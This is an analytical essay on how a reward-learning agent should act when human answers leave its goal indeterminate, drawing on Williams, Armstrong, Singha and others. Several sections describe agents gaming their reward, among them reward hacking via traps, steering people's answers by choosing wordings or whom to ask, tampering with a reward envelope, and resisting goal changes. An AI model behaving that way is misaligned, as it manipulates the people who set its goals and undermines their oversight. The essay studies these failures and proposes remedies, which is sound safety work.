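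A deeper objection is that expected reward treats indeterminacy as ignorance. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a selfish man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine. A person called Omega will come out. Alpha can pay for a last party, or invest the money so that Omega will be rich:

| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
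| Party | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha has a 50% chance of surviving as Omega, investing is worth 0 on average and the party −40, so he should invest. But the machine might instead change him so much that there is no fact about whether Omega is him. The numbers in the table stay the same, but Williams sees no rule for combining the columns, because the 50% was Alpha's chance of surviving and this case involves no chance.

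One reply is that indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance, as Williamson's account of vagueness implies. Williams accepts in *Indeterminate Oughts* that, if so, the usual rules for uncertainty would apply. Someone who rejects that view can still average the candidates, but the weights are then a compromise and need a separate justification. Equal weights seem fair for clicks and smiles, but odds of 400 to 1 do not, because they come from answers about a fact that does not exist.

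### The worst case and Armstrong's conservative mix

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage if there is no fact for them to describe. But a single absurd candidate can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose the agent's list also includes "smile" reversed, which penalises smiles. This candidate gives "clicks only" 0, "smiles only" −10 and the mixed policy −4. "Clicks only" now has the best worst case, so the agent chooses it.

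A designer can keep such candidates off the list, as Armstrong proposed in the AXRP interview for the reversed bank balance. A designer can also limit how pessimistic the agent is. michaelcohen describes a conservative agent, designed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose pessimism depends on a single number between 0 and 1. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more it has to observe before it starts acting. A probability cutoff would also remove absurd candidates, but after a run of misleading answers it might remove "smile" too.

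The worst-case rule also depends on how the agent scales the rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues) points out that any transformation that keeps a reward's order also keeps its preference ranking. Adding 10 to every "smile" reward doesn't change which outcomes "smile" favours, but the worst cases become 10 for "clicks only", 0 for "smiles only" and 4 for the mixed policy, so the agent now chooses "clicks only". Comparisons can't determine where a reward's zero is, even with Boltzmann errors.

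The agent could set the scale by scoring each candidate's worst available policy 0 and its best 10. This cancels the added constant and restores the mixed policy. But the scale then changes whenever the agent discovers a new best or worst policy, and Armstrong notes that every standard way of normalising rewards introduces some distortion.

Armstrong suggests giving an agent a deliberately over-cautious rule at first, such as a smooth minimum over the candidates, and letting it learn a more suitable kind of caution later. A smooth minimum lies between the average and the worst case. One common version is

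score = −(1/k) log Σ wᵢ exp(−k rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the policy's reward under candidate i, wᵢ is that candidate's weight, and k sets how cautious the agent is. When k is close to zero, the score is close to the average, and when k is large, it approaches the worst case. With equal weights, the policies score as follows:

| Caution k | Either extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
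| 1 | 0.69 | 4.00 |

If the agent uses its probabilities as weights, false confidence can still make it less cautious. At odds of 400 to 1 for "click", the "clicks only" policy scores 5.98 with k = 1, so the agent chooses it. With k = 2, "clicks only" scores 3.00, and the agent keeps the mixed policy.

Armstrong himself argues against both the minimum and the smooth minimum in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He imagines a trillion trillion things that might be essential, only one of which is. An agent that maximises the minimum protects them all as if each were essential. If one is already lost, the agent will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of getting it back.

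His alternative is to work out why caution is needed and build the reason into a weighted average. The square roots account for diminishing returns while still letting the agent trade a small risk under one candidate for a large gain under another. He admits he hasn't fully proved that this always does as well, and that people may be too bad at describing their own trade-offs for it to be safer in practice. The smooth minimum therefore still has a role as a temporary rule, which is how he proposed it.

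### Discounting rewards where annotators vary

An agent can also be cautious without a list of candidates, by trusting a reward less where people disagree about it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

score = μ / (1 + λ(a σₘ + b σₕ))

Here μ is the average estimate of the action's value, σₘ is how much several copies of the agent's value model disagree, and σₕ is how much the annotators' ratings vary. The numbers λ, a and b set the strength of the discount. Singha uses λ = 2 and a = b = 0.5, so the denominator is 1 + σₘ + σₕ.

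Suppose half the annotators rate "clicks only" 10 and half rate it 0, everyone rates the mixed policy 4, and the value models agree. "Clicks only" averages 5 with a standard deviation of 5, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. The mixed policy keeps its full score of 4. Even if the agent's estimate for "clicks only" rose to 9.98, its score would be only 1.66. The discount therefore still favors the mixed policy when the agent is falsely confident, as long as the agent keeps a record of how much people disagreed.

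Singha tested the method in grid worlds where the agent could reach a goal worth 10 or collect 4 from a trap that was actually harmful. The table shows how often different versions visited the trap in the final evaluation:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of uncertainty without discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
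| Discounts for the value models' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | About 0 |

On a larger grid with three traps, the full method reduced trap visits by about 93%, although the raw counts for that grid differ by a factor of about 30 between two of the paper's tables. The method was better at avoiding traps than at doing the task. Its true return on the small grid was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap would also score −4.0.

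These results are weak evidence about human disagreement because the annotators were simulated, and one of them was programmed to be much noisier at the traps. The test therefore shows that the discount works when annotators disagree more in dangerous places. Real annotators might all fall for the same trap, or disagree about something harmless. Singha acknowledges that the method needs testing with real people.

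The formula also fails for negative rewards, because dividing a loss makes it smaller. An action with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 5 scores −1, so the agent prefers it to a certain loss of 2. The paper's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume that the average is positive.

### Unanimity and a series of choices

Unanimity needs neither probabilities nor a common scale, but it often doesn't determine what the agent should do, as with the three policies. If the agent can toss a coin between the two extremes, unanimity rules out the mixed policy, because the gamble is worth 5 under each candidate. But the agent still can't use unanimity to choose between clicks, smiles and the coin.

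Unanimity can also permit a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off, as in Broome's version of Sartre's student. Suppose the agent gives up "clicks only" for "smiles only", which unanimity permits because the two are unranked. Later someone offers it a faulty version of "clicks only" that earns 9 under "click" and −1 under "smile". The faulty version is also unranked with "smiles only", so the agent may switch again. If it does, it ends up with a policy that is worse under both candidates than the one it started with.

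Williams replies that an agent may resolve an indeterminate question arbitrarily, but that its choice then constrains later choices. Once the agent has switched to smiles, it must keep acting as if "smile" were right and refuse the faulty policy. On this view, it would never choose the mixed policy, which isn't the best under either candidate.

*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to this theory, arguing that no basic rule of rationality connects what someone does at different times. The objection matters less for a machine, since its designer can give it a log of past choices whether or not rationality requires one. With that log, the designer could impose a milder rule than Williams's by forbidding the agent to accept any policy that is worse under every candidate than one it has given up.

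Williams distinguishes two ways of following his rule. An agent can stay undecided and keep records so that its actions don't conflict, or it can make up its mind arbitrarily. The first seems better for an agent that learns from people, because an agent that had made up its mind might have little reason to listen to them.

### What to ask next

Before it treats a case as undecided, the agent should find out whether a different question would help. The pattern of answers indicates which step to take:

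| Pattern of answers | Next step |
|---|---|
| Answers conflict, but each person has answered only once | Ask some people again, with the options in a different order |
| People repeat their answers, but the answers change with the wording or people read the question differently | Reword it, and make clear whether it is about their own wishes or the designer's meaning |
| People understand every wording, repeat their answers and still disagree | Ask for reasons |
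| The reasons mention something that no candidate includes, people reject both options, or the apparent errors concentrate on one kind of question | Add a candidate, and ask a question that separates it from the others |
| Nothing new comes up, people see strong reasons on both sides, and a small bonus doesn't settle the choice | Record the case as undecided |

The agent should ask for reasons only after repeating and rewording the question, because people can invent reasons for an answer they gave by accident. It can skip steps when the answers justify it. For instance, if several people reject both options straight away, it should look for a missing option before asking anyone to choose again.

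The last row doesn't apply to near-ties, where the agent can pick either option, or to clashes between people who each know what they want. In a clash, someone has to decide whose wishes count, and the agent should say so instead of recording "make people happy" as unclear.

An agent that has often had to add candidates should expect to be missing more. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that may crush objects on its way to a goal. People first estimate that they care about one in twelve of the objects. After the robot crushes some, they raise the estimate to one in nine and then one in six. The robot notices that they keep underestimating, assumes one in three, and takes a longer route that puts fewer objects at risk. The happy-people agent could similarly become more cautious if its past lists of candidates had usually been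 incomplete.

### When another answer has no value

Suppose the agent maximises expected reward, gives equal probability to "click" and "smile", and expects people to pick the better option 88% of the time. Without another answer, it expects a reward of 5. If it asks and follows the answer, it expects 8.8, so the answer seems to be worth 3.8.

This calculation assumes that one candidate is right. If nothing favours either, there is no fact for an answer to reveal, so choosing "clicks only" after hearing an "A" is no better than choosing it before. Let q be the probability that nothing favours either candidate. The value of another answer is then

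(1 − q) × 3.8

The value of another answer falls to 0.19 when q, the probability that nothing favours either option, is 95%, and to 0.04 when q is 99%. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should stop asking once q is above about 97%. Unlike the stopping rule based on information gain, this calculation values an answer only by how much it would improve the agent's choice. An agent that leaves out the possibility that nothing favours either option will value another answer at 3.8 every time its odds return to even.

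An answer may still show what one person wants or change the agent's estimate of q. If people with the authority to decide answer "clicks", the agent should follow their decision but record it as a decision, since a single decision doesn't show that "clicks" was right all along.

Besides a new feature or a new reason, any of these should lead the agent to reopen the case:

- The designer explains what the goal was for.
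- New people mostly agree, in a way that would be unlikely if nothing favoured either candidate.
- The people responsible make a decision or change an earlier one.

The agent should not reopen a question just because it gets another evenly split set of answers. It can also look for a better policy without asking more questions. A policy that earned 9 under both candidates would make the disagreement matter much less.

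Leaving a question undecided has drawbacks. Armstrong calls some human concepts fuzzy, meaning that even complete knowledge of the universe and human brains wouldn't make them precise. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that an agent with a permanently fuzzy goal could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. The agent might even hinder people from working out their values, because they could then want to change its goal. Armstrong replies that a known loss can be better than the likely failure of maximising the wrong goal, especially if human values have diminishing returns. His reply justifies accepting some waste, but it doesn't address the possibility that the agent resists change. People must therefore still be able to settle an undecided case, even when the agent has no reason to ask again.

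### Steering the answers

Armstrong warns that an agent that can predict the answer to each wording of a question can in effect choose its own reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts the first parent's answer. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Similarly, if clicks are easier to produce than smiles, the happy-people agent has an incentive to use the wording that makes people answer "click".

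Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts that the agent can't affect, so asking only reveals them. Some processes can't be rigged but can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded when it wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

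The researchers trained agents on the career example in a small grid, where each step costs 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
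| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent stays at even odds by not asking, so it values the money at half of 10. An agent can therefore steer its reward by refusing to ask as well as by choosing the question.

Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened without the agent's influence. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write the reward itself. If the reward is instead whatever someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For clicks and smiles, the designer could fix a set of question wordings in advance and tell the agent to learn how people would have answered them without its involvement.

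This remedy removes the incentive to steer, but somebody has to choose the default. In the experiments, the default was to ask the mother, which made her answer the correct one. If one fair wording leads people to "click" and another to "smile", whoever chooses one as the default decides the case. It would be more honest to include both wordings and record the case as undecided if the answers still conflict.

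The remedy also makes it harder for people to change the agent's goal later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to work out much in advance, including what counts as "asking". This conflicts with reopening cases when people think of new reasons, since a capable agent could prompt those reasons. Armstrong's other proposal, that the agent learn which questions people consider manipulative, leaves more room for change. The agent can test its understanding by asking people about sample questions, though it could steer those answers too. He suggests adding extra caution once people can no longer teach the agent anything. In the meantime, designers can reduce the risk by having someone other than the agent choose the wordings and decide when to reopen a case.
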